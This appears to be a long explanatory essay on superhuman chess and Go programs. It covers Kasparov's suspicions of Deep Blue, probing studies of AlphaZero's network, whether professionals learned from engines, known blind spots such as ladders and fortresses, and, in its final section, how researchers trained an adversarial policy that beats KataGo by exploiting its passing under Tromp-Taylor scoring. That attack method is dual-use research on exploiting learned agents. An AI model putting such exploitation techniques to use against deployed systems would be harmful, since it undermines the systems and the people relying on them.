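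There is much better evidence that game 2 shook Kasparov. He wrote soon afterward that it had left a "scar in my memory" and spoiled his concentration for the rest of the match. Keene (1997), in *How Kasparov lost*, thought Kasparov had beaten himself by being in awe of the machine. Greengard's account is close to Campbell's but begins a day later. Kasparov had set the kind of trap that computers always fell for, offering pawns that the machine could take only by giving up its control of the position. Deep Blue declined them and played a strong, quiet bishop move. After that, Greengard said, Kasparov gave it the benefit of the doubt.

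Kasparov kept asking how a machine that found the bishop move could have missed an easy draw, and he suggested that a human had helped it. Schaeffer and Plaat reply that the bishop move and the oversight came from the same search. Deep Blue could search deep enough to find the reasons for the bishop move, but the draw lay a few moves beyond that depth. Such play would seem wildly inconsistent from a person, but it is normal for a program with a fixed limit on its search depth.

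### Telling insight from error

Kasparov had difficulty because the good move and the bad one both looked strange. So did the moves in a tablebase win and the points that AlphaGo gave away. How strange a move looks depends on what the observer is used to, and is a poor guide to whether the move is good.

An exact solution shows whether a move is good, but tablebases cover only chess positions with a handful of pieces, and the game starts with 32. Game results are easier to get, but they are better evidence about players than about moves, because a strong player can win despite a mistake, as Deep Blue did in game 2. AlphaZero's record over 1,000 games is good evidence that its style of play works. Testing a single move would require many games from the same position, some with that move and some with an alternative.

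Hyatt posted Deep Blue's log for the bishop move, which helps explain the choice. The machine at first preferred to go after the pawns with its queen, and rated this as an advantage of about half a pawn. When it searched one step deeper, that advantage shrank to about a third of a pawn and the bishop move came out slightly ahead, so it switched. There is no sign of human intervention or randomness in the log. In game 1, by contrast, the move played was not the one the machine had chosen.

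The most practical test is usually a deeper search by a stronger program. In *Deep Blue's cheating move*, Albert Silver (2015) checked the move before the bishop move, when Deep Blue first declined to go after the pawns with its queen. The three leading chess programs in 2015 all made the same choice. Their analysis also made the choice look less impressive than it had to Kasparov, because Komodo, one of the three, found that the queen move would also have kept a strong advantage if White had followed it with the bishop move.

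Albert Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, did the same for a run of moves in game 4 that had dismayed commentators. John Nunn, a grandmaster who annotated the match, had objected to each of them:

| Deep Blue's move | Nunn's opinion | Komodo's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 22, a small pawn move at the edge | Extremely odd, no visible purpose | The same move |
| 23, a knight move that undid an earlier one | Floundering | The same move |
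| 24, a pawn advance in front of its own king | Very ugly and reckless | The same move |
| 26, a further advance of that pawn | Inconsistent, weakens the king | A quiet knight move |

Komodo agreed with Deep Blue three times and with Nunn once. But it rated White's position after the first three moves as only slightly better than even, which suggests the moves were reasonable rather than brilliant.

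Deeper search also corrected Nunn's analysis of a later position in the same game. Using the best software of the late 1990s, he had concluded that Kasparov missed a win, but Komodo found a defense. Deep Blue's log shows that the program had found the same defense during the game.

However, Komodo and Deep Blue both relied on alpha-beta search and evaluation functions written by people, so they could share a misjudgment. Their agreement on a quiet pawn move is weaker evidence than a line of play that a skeptic can follow to the end.

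## Can people understand and learn what the programs know?

People can't always learn from a program's correct moves. Nobody has learned to play the 549-move win in the chess tablebases, which contain no explanations of the moves. AlphaGo's early corner invasion looked just as odd at first, but professionals soon copied it. When people call a program's play alien, they may mean that humans can't learn it, or only that they hadn't seen it before. To find out which is true, researchers have examined AlphaZero's network and measured what human players learn from programs.

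### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero trained without human games, so its network would not necessarily represent chess in terms a person would recognize. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it does, studying the network without the search.

A position passes through 20 layers of the network, and each layer turns it into a list of 16,384 numbers. The researchers chose concepts that a computer can calculate, such as whether a player still has both bishops, or the king-safety score in an older version of Stockfish. For each concept, they fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of one layer's numbers, to match the concept's value on up to 100,000 positions from human games. They kept the probe simple because a more complicated one might calculate the concept itself, even if the network did not represent it.

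They then tested the probe on positions it had not seen, scoring it on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They repeated this for every layer and at many points in training, using 116 concepts of their own and the parts of Stockfish's evaluation. They also tried the probes on the raw input and on an untrained network. Where those probes scored low and the probes on the trained network scored high, the difference had to come from training.

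Probes found many human concepts in the network. In the study's preprint, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that a probe predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation with a score above 0.75 from the tenth layer onward and after 64,000 of the million training steps. A probe could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network looks ahead a little even before the search begins.

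For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose sharply. The researchers also used the concepts to predict the network's value estimates, to see which ones mattered to its judgment. Material (the worth of the pieces) and space had a measurable effect by 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps and became important only from about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the values the network implicitly gave the pieces were close to those in beginners' books.

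Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a coauthor, described a similar order before seeing these results. He compared games between versions from different stages of training. The version trained for 16,000 steps evaluated material poorly, while the later ones differed mainly in how well they evaluated king safety and predicted which attacks would succeed.

Human beginners also learn the value of the pieces first, but programs don't always learn things in the same order as people. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* reports that AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn ladders, a repeating pattern of capture that novices pick up quickly.

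A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. The information may also be about something that tends to accompany the concept, rather than the concept itself. Some probes failed, especially those for concepts about pawns.

The largest errors were sometimes informative. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe rated White higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's search plays such exchanges out, so its evaluation function can ignore them. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so its network has to account for the rest of the exchange.

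### Different routes through the openings

McGrath and colleagues also compared how AlphaZero's opening play changed during training with how human openings changed over five centuries. They measured the variety of White's first moves by entropy, in bits. An entropy of b bits is equivalent to choosing evenly among 2<sup>b</sup> moves, which gives the last column here:

| First moves | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
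|---|---|---|
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps | 2.86 bits | 7.3 |

Early human players nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and later players gradually found alternatives. AlphaZero began with all 20 legal first moves equally likely and discarded the bad ones. The two histories are only loosely comparable, because the human records come mostly from fairly strong players, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner. The noise in AlphaZero's training games also kept some probability on every move.

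Chance in training can strongly affect which opening moves AlphaZero prefers. In the Ruy Lopez, Black has two main replies to White's third move, a one-square pawn move and a knight move called the Berlin defense. Human experts long considered the Berlin slightly inferior, until Kramnik championed it at the top level. Many now regard the two as equally good. When the researchers trained AlphaZero four times, two of the networks gave the pawn move a prior probability of more than 85%, and the other two gave the Berlin nearly 90% or more.

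A program's strong preference may reflect knowledge that people lack, or it may be an accident of one training run. Someone who studies only one of these networks could easily mistake such an accident for the right answer.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probes can find only concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people might not have and tried to teach them to people.

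They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. In each, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines it had rejected. They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, that satisfied

v · z<sup>+</sup><sub>t</sub> ≥ v · z<sup>−</sup><sub>t</sub> at every step t.

Here z<sup>+</sup> is the list of numbers in one layer of the network as it processes the preferred line, and z<sup>−</sup> is the corresponding list for a rejected line. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The inequality means that the concept scores at least as high throughout the preferred line as in the rejected one. For ideas about avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also kept the total size of the weights small, which leaves most of them at zero.

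This produced far more candidates than anyone could study, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Can another network learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Is it new?** They checked whether the weights could be reconstructed more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

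About 18 in every thousand candidates passed both filters. The second filter compares how AlphaZero's network represents human games and its own games, so it tests only indirectly whether an idea is new to people.

The students were four grandmasters, whom Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) name in their preprint as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. For each of three or four concepts, each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in four positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and main lines for those positions, and finally tried new positions illustrating the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

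| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

One position shows what people could learn from AlphaZero. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square when a pawn advanced to attack it. Although this seems to waste a move, the pawn's advance weakened the cover around Black's king. In one line, White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever".

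In a less successful case, a grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move because Black could reply with a rook move that kept some extra material. AlphaZero's analysis went beyond that reply and rated the rook as badly placed. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else. Schut and colleagues suggest that these players may have learned the idea but trusted familiar strategies more.

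The study is too small to show much more than that such teaching is possible. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Given how many concepts had higher scores after teaching and how many had lower ones, the standard error should be at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would still be unlikely to be pure chance, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported.

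Scores may also have risen because the new puzzles were easier, or because the first round taught the players to look for strange moves. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities, though they doubt that players this experienced would need the hint. A comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles between the two tests would have helped test these explanations, but the study had none.

### Have Go professionals improved?

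Professional Go offers much more data, though without the control of an experiment. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) examined the first 60 moves of more than 100,000 professional games from 1950 to 2021, nearly six million decisions in all.

They had a strong program estimate the chance of winning after the human's move and after its own favorite, and scored the decision as

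quality = 100 − (win rate of the program's move − win rate of the human's move).

If the program's move would win 54% of the time and the human's 51%, the human scores 97. A game's novelty score is 60 minus the move number of the first move not already in the database. A game whose first new move is move 9 scores 51, and one whose first new move is move 15 scores 45.

Human players' decisions became both better and more novel after superhuman programs appeared, and new moves became associated with better decisions. Scientific American reports that after 2017 most of the new moves came within the first 35 moves. Shin's team suggests that the programs prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

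A competitive Go player disputes this in the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* An earlier paper by a related group had found that the improvement disappeared after move 60, which is why the later paper stopped its analysis there. A full game lasts about 240 moves, and the blogger says the first 60 rarely decide it. Players know most of the early corner sequences by heart, and the blogger typically makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60. In the blogger's view, professionals have memorized the programs' favorite openings and play the rest of the game no better than before.

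Shin's team had considered whether memorization explained the gains. They reasoned that if it did, the gains should disappear once a game contained a new move or a player departed from the program's first choice. The gains persisted in both cases.

The blogger replies that this test suits chess, where players memorize positions of the whole board, better than Go, where they memorize patterns in separate corners. Go players can combine familiar corners into a new whole-board position without having to think. In one of the blogger's practice games, the position at move 7 matched none in a database of 80,000 games, yet both players were still following memorized patterns at move 36. Departing from the program's first choice is also weak evidence that players are thinking for themselves, because early in the game ten or more moves are often nearly equal in value, and players know many of them.

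This objection to the novelty measure is convincing. The claim that professionals have not improved after move 60 is less secure, partly because of a flaw the blogger points out in the quality measure. In an even game, an early one-point mistake can reduce the win rate by 10 to 20 percentage points. Once one side is far ahead, making or avoiding the same mistake hardly changes the win rate, so the measure could miss some improvement late in the game.

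The form of the teaching may matter as well. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) analyzed 1.3 million professional moves and compared the effects of two programs that gave players different material to learn from. The essayist Henrik Karlsson reports that Shin, Kim and Kim attribute the improvement to Leela Zero, a free Go program that showed the reasoning behind a move, whereas AlphaGo showed only the move. "Reasoning" here means the lines the program considered and its estimates of them, without an explanation in words, much like the material the grandmasters studied.

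### How much have people absorbed?

Openings are the clearest case, but there is also some evidence of change later in the game. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly different parts of the board depend on each other. They used KataGo to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, added a stone at a random empty point, and recorded which predictions changed together. From many such trials they calculated a number they call tension, which is high when one move can affect many unsettled areas at once.

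In professional games, tension over the first 200 moves was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise in 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its old level. Since 2016, professionals have come close to Leela Zero on this measure. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo's match with Lee, so AlphaGo can't have started it, but the researchers note that the first reasonably strong programs using Monte Carlo tree search appeared around 2008.

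Beginners' games have more tension than experts' games, because beginners leave local fights unsettled, so higher tension does not mean better play. Cerioli and colleagues also found that in close games, professionals make more and more errors through the late middlegame, while programs in computer tournaments seem to keep their error rates low. So professionals now play more complicated positions but still struggle with them. If so, an unchanged error rate after move 60 could hide some progress, because the positions have become harder.

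Even the best players often choose different moves from the programs. The blog Live in the Future reports a Korean study from 2022 in which Shin Jin-seo chose KataGo's move 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals. Many of his other moves may have been just as good.

People have been slower to explain what the programs know than to imitate it. The scores of McGrath and colleagues' probes mostly stop rising by about the tenth of the network's 20 layers, so the human concepts they tested mainly describe the first half of its computation. When they looked for patterns in the later layers without specifying concepts in advance, they could not explain most of what they found. Schut and colleagues could describe the plan in each position they used to teach a concept, but they concede that it may not be clear what the positions for a concept have in common.

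Some of AlphaZero's moves may also be poor choices even for a person who understands them. The 2023 preprint points out that AlphaZero can defend complicated positions by calculating more than a human can, and that nothing in its training rewards a quick win. Human players also get tired and run short of time, so they have more reason to simplify when they are ahead.

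## What mistakes did strong programs make before anyone trained an attacker?

People knew of many bad moves by strong programs before researchers began training other programs to find them. Some occurred in ordinary games, and players and puzzle composers provoked others by deliberately trying to confuse a computer.

### Move 78

Lee Sedol had lost the first three games to AlphaGo when they played the fourth on March 13, 2016. AlphaGo, playing Black, had built a large sphere of influence at the top of the board, and Go Magic puts its lead at about ten points. Lee had left several of his stones unsettled, and the area looked sealed off. At move 78 he wedged a stone between Black's stones near the center, which turned several minor weaknesses into a serious threat. The move, nicknamed "God's Touch", was the other one that DeepMind rated at 1 in 10,000.

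Demis Hassabis tweeted that AlphaGo's reply at move 79 was a mistake, but that AlphaGo thought it was doing well until move 87. He then clarified that by "thought" he meant only the output of the value network. According to WGBH's *After Three Losses Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016), that output was about 70% at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87. For eight moves, AlphaGo chose its play using a badly wrong estimate.

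AlphaGo's play then got worse. Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go* relays a report from the match that some of the moves looked more like mistakes than strategies. Several used up threats that Black might have needed later. This was probably because AlphaGo got no credit for losing narrowly. When every sensible move seems to lose, a crude threat can get the highest estimated chance of winning, because the search includes a few lines in which the opponent fails to answer it. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*).

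Unlike move 37, move 78 has not held up as sound. Stronger programs have since found that it should not have worked, and Go Magic says Black was still comfortably ahead after it. It won the game because this version of AlphaGo did not find the right reply.

Straight after the game, Hassabis said that DeepMind wasn't sure what had happened. Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who had placed AlphaGo's stones during the match, discussed the loss in a talk at Leiden University that June. Notes on the talk appear in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a forum thread started by wineandgolover. Huang's slide listed two possible causes, each with a question mark: the answer lay too deep in the search tree, or the value network was weak in such positions because it had trained on too few like them. Huang said that the latest version played the position correctly, and the poster who took the notes had the impression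 that this was mostly due to more training.

The low prior of move 78, which people sometimes blame for the collapse, can explain why AlphaGo had not prepared for the move, but not why it answered badly. Once the stone was on the board, its prior no longer mattered, and AlphaGo could search for a reply as usual. After that search, AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, which points to Huang's two candidate explanations.

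Hsu (2020) summarizes an interview in which David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, said the program had "holes" that showed up in about one game in five. Silver had predicted before the match that AlphaGo might lose one game this way. If each game had an independent one-in-five chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one failure over five games was 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%.

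AlphaGo may have made another mistake in game 5. Michael Redmond thought its move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in game 4, though AlphaGo went on to win. In his post on the game, Hassabis wrote that what looked like an early mistake might have been a good new idea.

### Ladders

According to Hsu, one reason for developing AlphaZero was to remove these holes. But programs that learned entirely from self-play had holes of their own, and the best documented is one that beginners rarely have.

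A ladder starts when the attacker reduces an enemy stone to one liberty. The defender extends the stone, which gives it two liberties, and the attacker takes one of them away. The same two moves then repeat one step further along a diagonal. If the ladder reaches the edge of the board, the defender has no room left to extend and loses the whole chain. If it runs into another of the defender's stones first, the chain escapes, and the attacker is left with a trail of weak stones on both sides. A single stone in the opposite corner can therefore decide whether a ladder works.

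People learn to read ladders early because each side has only one sensible move at every step, so a player can trace the diagonal across the board by eye. Facebook AI (2019) notes that human players commonly look 30 or more moves ahead. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late, but DeepMind said the finished program read every ladder that mattered in the games it had analyzed.

An early version of ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, including Shin Jin-seo, then ranked fifth. Its estimated chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly during these games, but the professionals could not keep the advantage. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) cites ladders as an example of the weaknesses behind these drops.

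Tian and colleagues then collected 100 difficult ladder positions and tested the program on them throughout a new training run. Its results generally improved for a while, got worse whenever the researchers reduced the size of the training steps, and then recovered. The program was still making mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits per move generally helped but did not eliminate them.

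Some invented numbers show why a search can struggle with a line that has almost no branches. Suppose a ladder takes 40 moves to reach the stone that decides it, and at each step the search sends a fixed share of its visits to the next ladder move:

| Share of visits that continue the ladder | Visits reaching the end, out of 1,600 | Visits reaching the end, out of 6,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24 | 95 |
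| 80% | 0.2 | 0.9 |

At 80%, even the larger search will often fail to reach the end of the ladder. It then has to rely on the value network, which is bad at evaluating half-finished ladders.

Tian and colleagues suspect that the network has trouble with ladders because it is convolutional, meaning that it detects small local patterns and combines them layer by layer. They think this design is poorly suited to following a ladder, so the network memorizes particular cases instead.

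Leela Zero was also known among its users for misreading ladders, and Wang and colleagues report that the weakness occurs across many models, even with thousands of visits per move. In KataGo, separate, ordinary code works out the ladders and passes the answers to the network as extra inputs.

### Other blind spots in Go

Wang and colleagues list several more weaknesses, drawing largely on discussions with David Wu, KataGo's creator. Programs have occasionally missed that one side could capture a very large group on the next move, in slightly unusual positions that an intermediate player would judge correctly. Wu dealt with this by giving KataGo's network each group's number of liberties as an input.

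Programs also had trouble with some openings. In some variations of the Flying Dagger, a corner sequence named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting, a player must find unusual moves to avoid falling behind. Wu added a large collection of these variations to KataGo's training, but other programs still play some of them poorly.

In mirror Go, one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. Programs don't normally train against this, but it seldom beats them, because a game is long enough that an ordinary good move usually breaks the symmetry.

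Wang and colleagues also built a position by hand that is easy for people and hard for KataGo. Black's stones form several separate columns, and Black wins by connecting them all and capturing a large white group. Two empty points lie between each pair of neighboring columns, and a black stone on either point connects them, so whenever White plays on one, Black only has to play on the other. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time.

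The researchers think the difficulty is that Black has to follow this simple rule without a single lapse. If winning took 20 correct replies in a row, a player with a 2.5% chance of error on each would lose 40% of the games. A person who has understood the rule can apply it every time, whereas KataGo evaluates each position from scratch.

Most of these repairs depended on somebody noticing the problem and knowing enough about Go to write a fix. Wang and colleagues point out that this approach cannot fix a weakness nobody knows about. Some known hard cases also remain unsolved. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) mentions a notoriously difficult problem in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a famous Japanese collection, that analysis with programs like AlphaZero has not definitively solved.

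### The horizon effect

The phrase "too deep in the tree" on Huang's slide described a problem that chess programmers had known for decades as the horizon effect. A program that searches to a limited depth cannot distinguish preventing a loss from postponing it beyond that depth.

Suppose a program looks six half-moves ahead, three for each side, and its opponent will capture its trapped bishop on the sixth. The program can first offer a pawn with a threat, and the opponent will take the pawn. The offer and the capture use up two half-moves, so the bishop now falls on the eighth. Because the search stops at the sixth, it counts the loss of the pawn but not the loss of the bishop, and the program gives up the pawn. On its next turn the bishop is again six half-moves from capture, and the same reasoning may lead the program to give up another pawn.

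Programs play out captures and checks before evaluating a position, but this helps only if the trouble has already started when the search stops. Deep Blue had a similar problem in game 2 against Kasparov, when it failed to see that he could draw.

People who rely on engines can make the same error. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) recounts the eighth game of the 2004 world championship match between Vladimir Kramnik and Peter Leko. Kramnik had prepared a line that his engine rated as winning for him. Leko let his own engine run longer, found that his attack on the king would succeed before Kramnik's advanced pawn could decide the game, and won.

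Zahavy and colleagues say that current engines solve that position easily, but that similar cases still turn up regularly when an engine has little time. Anish Giri, a Dutch grandmaster, has given this as a reason top players rent powerful computers to prepare. The horizon still exists, but deeper search has pushed it so far out that it rarely matters in a normal game.

### Fortresses and Penrose's position

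Searching deeper helps less when the extra moves change nothing important. This happens in a fortress, where one side has far less material but the other cannot break through. In one example from Zahavy and colleagues, White has an extra light-squared bishop, but the pawns are locked together and Black's weak points are all on dark squares. Black draws by moving the king back and forth. The researchers then made a version in which White has nine light-squared bishops. It is still a draw, because none of them can attack a dark square.

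A person can see without calculating that the position is a draw. Every line an engine searches ends with White several pieces ahead, which means a win in nearly all other positions. The 50-move rule makes the draw official only after 100 half-moves, and White has many harmless moves to try at each turn.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose publicized the best-known position of this kind in 2017, as part of an effort to learn what is unique about the human brain. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, and White has only a king and four pawns. But the queen and rooks are stuck behind a wall of pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White draws by keeping the king on light squares.

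Zahavy and colleagues tried variations of this position on a web version of Stockfish running below full strength. Stockfish correctly rated the position as a draw with only one black bishop on the board, but not with two, although the second bishop was as useless as the first. Once Black had enough material, it seems to have outweighed the other evidence in Stockfish's evaluation.

A small version of AlphaZero made different mistakes on Penrose's original position. Its network rated the position as a win for White before searching, but the program rated it as a loss for White after searching. The network also gave about the same prior probability to moves that draw and moves that lose.

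### Can a program learn to recognize them?

Zahavy and colleagues collected 53 positions: fortresses, Penrose's position, another that Penrose composed, and variations on them. A program solved a position if its evaluation after searching was close to the true result. The small AlphaZero solved less than 4% of them with a million search steps per position.

The researchers then trained the program again, starting half of its self-play games from puzzles instead of the normal opening position, without giving it the answers. This time it got 96% right, and 100% after further changes. One change was to start some games with part of the 50-move count already used up, so that the draw was close enough for the program to reach it.

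This is good evidence against the idea that such positions are beyond computers in principle. It does not show that the program had learned what a fortress is. In a further test, the researchers held back 17 positions and trained on the other 36:

| Positions held back | Correct |
|---|---|
| A random selection, with similar positions left in the training set | 15 of 17 |
| Penrose's original position and all its variations | 2 of 17 |

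At least 41 of the 53 positions are draws, including 15 of the 17 in the second row. After training on dozens of blocked positions, most of them drawn, the program still failed to recognize a new kind of blocked position as a draw.

Zahavy and colleagues attribute the original weakness to self-play, which rarely reaches positions like these. They reasoned that a team of players with different habits would see a wider range of positions, so they trained one network to play as ten different players, with an extra input specifying which one. Nine received a small additional reward for keeping their pieces on different squares from the other players' pieces, and the tenth trained only to win.

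For each puzzle, all ten players searched separately, and a formula chose one player's answer based on how promising its search looked. The researchers also counted how often at least one player was right, which is the most that any such formula could achieve. These are the results for the larger versions of the programs, with 100 million search steps per position, alongside Stockfish 15 with 20 minutes:

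| | Fortress and Penrose positions (53) | Puzzles chosen to trick engines (15) | Hard puzzles from computer chess enthusiasts (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AlphaZero | 45% | 30% | 66% |
| Team member trained only to win | 50% | 42% | 68% |
| Team, answer chosen by formula | 50% | 42% | 78% |
| Team, at least one player right | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Stockfish 15 | 57% | 51% | 88% |

The team did better than ordinary AlphaZero on every set. But on the fortress positions, the formula did no better than the single player trained only to win, so the improvement there came from training alongside varied players rather than from combining their answers. The gap between the third and fourth rows shows that the formula often picked a wrong answer when another player had the right one.

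None of the scores on the fortress positions is impressive, since a program that called every position a draw would have scored at least 77%. Crystal, a relative of Stockfish with special code for detecting fortresses, scored 58%. With only two minutes per position, it scored 54% and Stockfish 15 scored 42%, so the special code mainly saved time.

Stockfish has since reached version 19, and the newer versions may evaluate fortresses better. Their higher ratings are weak evidence of this, because fortresses are so rare in ordinary games that an engine can gain many rating points without evaluating them correctly.

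Mistakes in simple endings are easier to measure, because tablebases give the right answer. In *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), Haque, Wei and Müller compared Leela Chess Zero's moves with tablebases and counted those that threw away a win or a draw. Search corrected most of the network's mistakes, but not all. This weakness no longer matters much in practice, since engines can use tablebases.

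### Playing against the machine

Chess players have long looked for ways to win by exploiting such weaknesses. The usual approach is to lock the pawns together, which removes the tactical chances that computers handle best, and then wait.

In the most famous demonstration, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, in a fast game in 2008. Zahavy and colleagues describe how he closed the position, offered sacrifices and got Rybka to press too hard until it lost. The sacrifices helped because they put Rybka ahead in material, and an engine that evaluates its position as better scores a draw as worse than playing on. As the 50-move limit approaches, it will make a weakening pawn move to keep the game going. A human player with the same extra material could have seen that there was no way through and accepted the draw.

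Such wins became rarer as engines improved. Nakamura later used similar tactics against Mittens, a strong program on Chess.com, and drew.

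## How did amateurs beat a superhuman Go program?

Nakamura beat Rybka by using what chess players already knew about engines. In Go, researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It found a reliable way to win, and people then learned the method by studying its games. Researchers call the attacking program the adversary and its target the victim.

### Earlier trained attacks

The technique comes from work on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used humanlike figures that another team had trained through self-play to compete in simple sports. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The original blocker won 47% of the time. Gleave's team froze the runner's network and trained a new blocker against it, using less than 3% as many steps as the runner's training had taken. The new blocker won 86% of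 the time without ever standing up, lying contorted on the ground instead.

When the researchers replaced the new blocker with a figure that lay limp or moved at random, the runner won more than 99% of the time, so unfamiliarity alone did not explain its losses. They also hid the opponent from the runner by feeding it a fixed, typical position for the other figure. The runner then did worse against the normal blocker, which won 78% of the time, but it beat the new blocker in 99% of games. The new blocker had been winning through the effect of its posture on the runner's network, and hardly ever by getting in the way.

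Timbers, Bard and colleagues applied a similar method to board games and poker in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022). If one player's strategy never changes, finding the best way to beat it becomes an ordinary learning problem. Their program learned through tree search, but the search used the opponent's own policy on the opponent's turns. The method usually came close to the best possible result against a simple opponent in games small enough to calculate that result.

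Wang and colleagues also attacked a copy of AlphaZero that played Go. They report winning 90% of games when it played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits per move. Its exploitability was therefore at least 0.4 without search and 0.15 with it. It is unclear whether the copy was superhuman, because it had never played a person or KataGo. They estimated its strength at 800 visits through three different chains of comparison. The lowest estimate put it among the top 300 human players, and the highest put it slightly above Lee Sedol.

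KataGo was a better test. It was the strongest Go program available to the public, and anyone could download it and check the results.

### Training an opponent for KataGo

The adversary that Wang's team trained could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its advantage came from its preparation, because the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position and see which moves it favored. The attack did not use the numbers inside the network.

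The adversary's training followed KataGo's own method, with a few changes. The adversary played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games, instead of against itself. It trained only on positions where it was its turn to move, because training on KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary also searched differently from a normal Go program, which uses its own networks to pick moves for both sides. The adversary used its own networks only on its own turns. On KataGo's turns, it ran KataGo's policy network and picked a move at random according to the network's probabilities.

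Suppose the adversary is considering a trap that KataGo can escape with a single move, and KataGo's network gives that move a probability of 2%. A normal search soon finds the escape, concentrates on it and rejects the trap. The adversary's search follows the escape in only about 2 of every 100 visits, so the trap keeps a high average value and the adversary plays it. This method would work very badly against a good human player, who would find the escape.

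The prediction is accurate only if KataGo plays without search, since it might find the escape by searching. The researchers also built a version that ran a full KataGo search for every predicted reply, but that multiplied the computation by the number of visits in each search. They used the version that needed less computation for training and most of the tests.

The adversary's network began with random settings, so at first it lost almost every game. It could still learn something from its losses, because KataGo's training method also trains a network to predict the final score and the owner of each point. To give the adversary a chance of winning, the researchers started it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved it on to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. Once it had caught up with the strongest version, they increased KataGo's search, usually doubling the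 visits at each stage, up to 131,072 per move. In most of these stages, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

The adversary used 600 visits per move. Its network was much smaller than KataGo's and needed about one-fiftieth as much computation to evaluate a position.

### The pass attack

The first successful adversary walled off one corner, scattered some stones across the rest of the board, and otherwise let KataGo have that area. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

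Two people would have agreed to remove the stray stones before scoring. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the stones stayed on the board and canceled most of KataGo's territory, because an empty area that touches both colors counts for neither side. The version used in these games did remove stones from areas that were safe even if their owner passed for the rest of the game, but KataGo stopped playing before its area was that secure.

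An invented example shows the size of the effect. The adversary is Black, and each side has 60 stones on the board. Twenty of Black's stones wall off a corner with 90 empty points, and the other 40 are scattered outside it. The rest of the board has 151 empty points, all in areas that touch both colors. KataGo, as White, gets 6.5 points of komi.

| | Adversary | KataGo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
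| The players agree to remove the strays | 110 | 257.5 | KataGo wins by 147.5 |
| Both pass and the strays stay on the board | 150 | 66.5 | Adversary wins by 83.5 |

The real games were similar. In a sample of 250, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last stone, its network gave it a better than 99.5% chance of winning and predicted an average margin of about 134 points. It then passed and lost by an average of 86 points.

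This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Even without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

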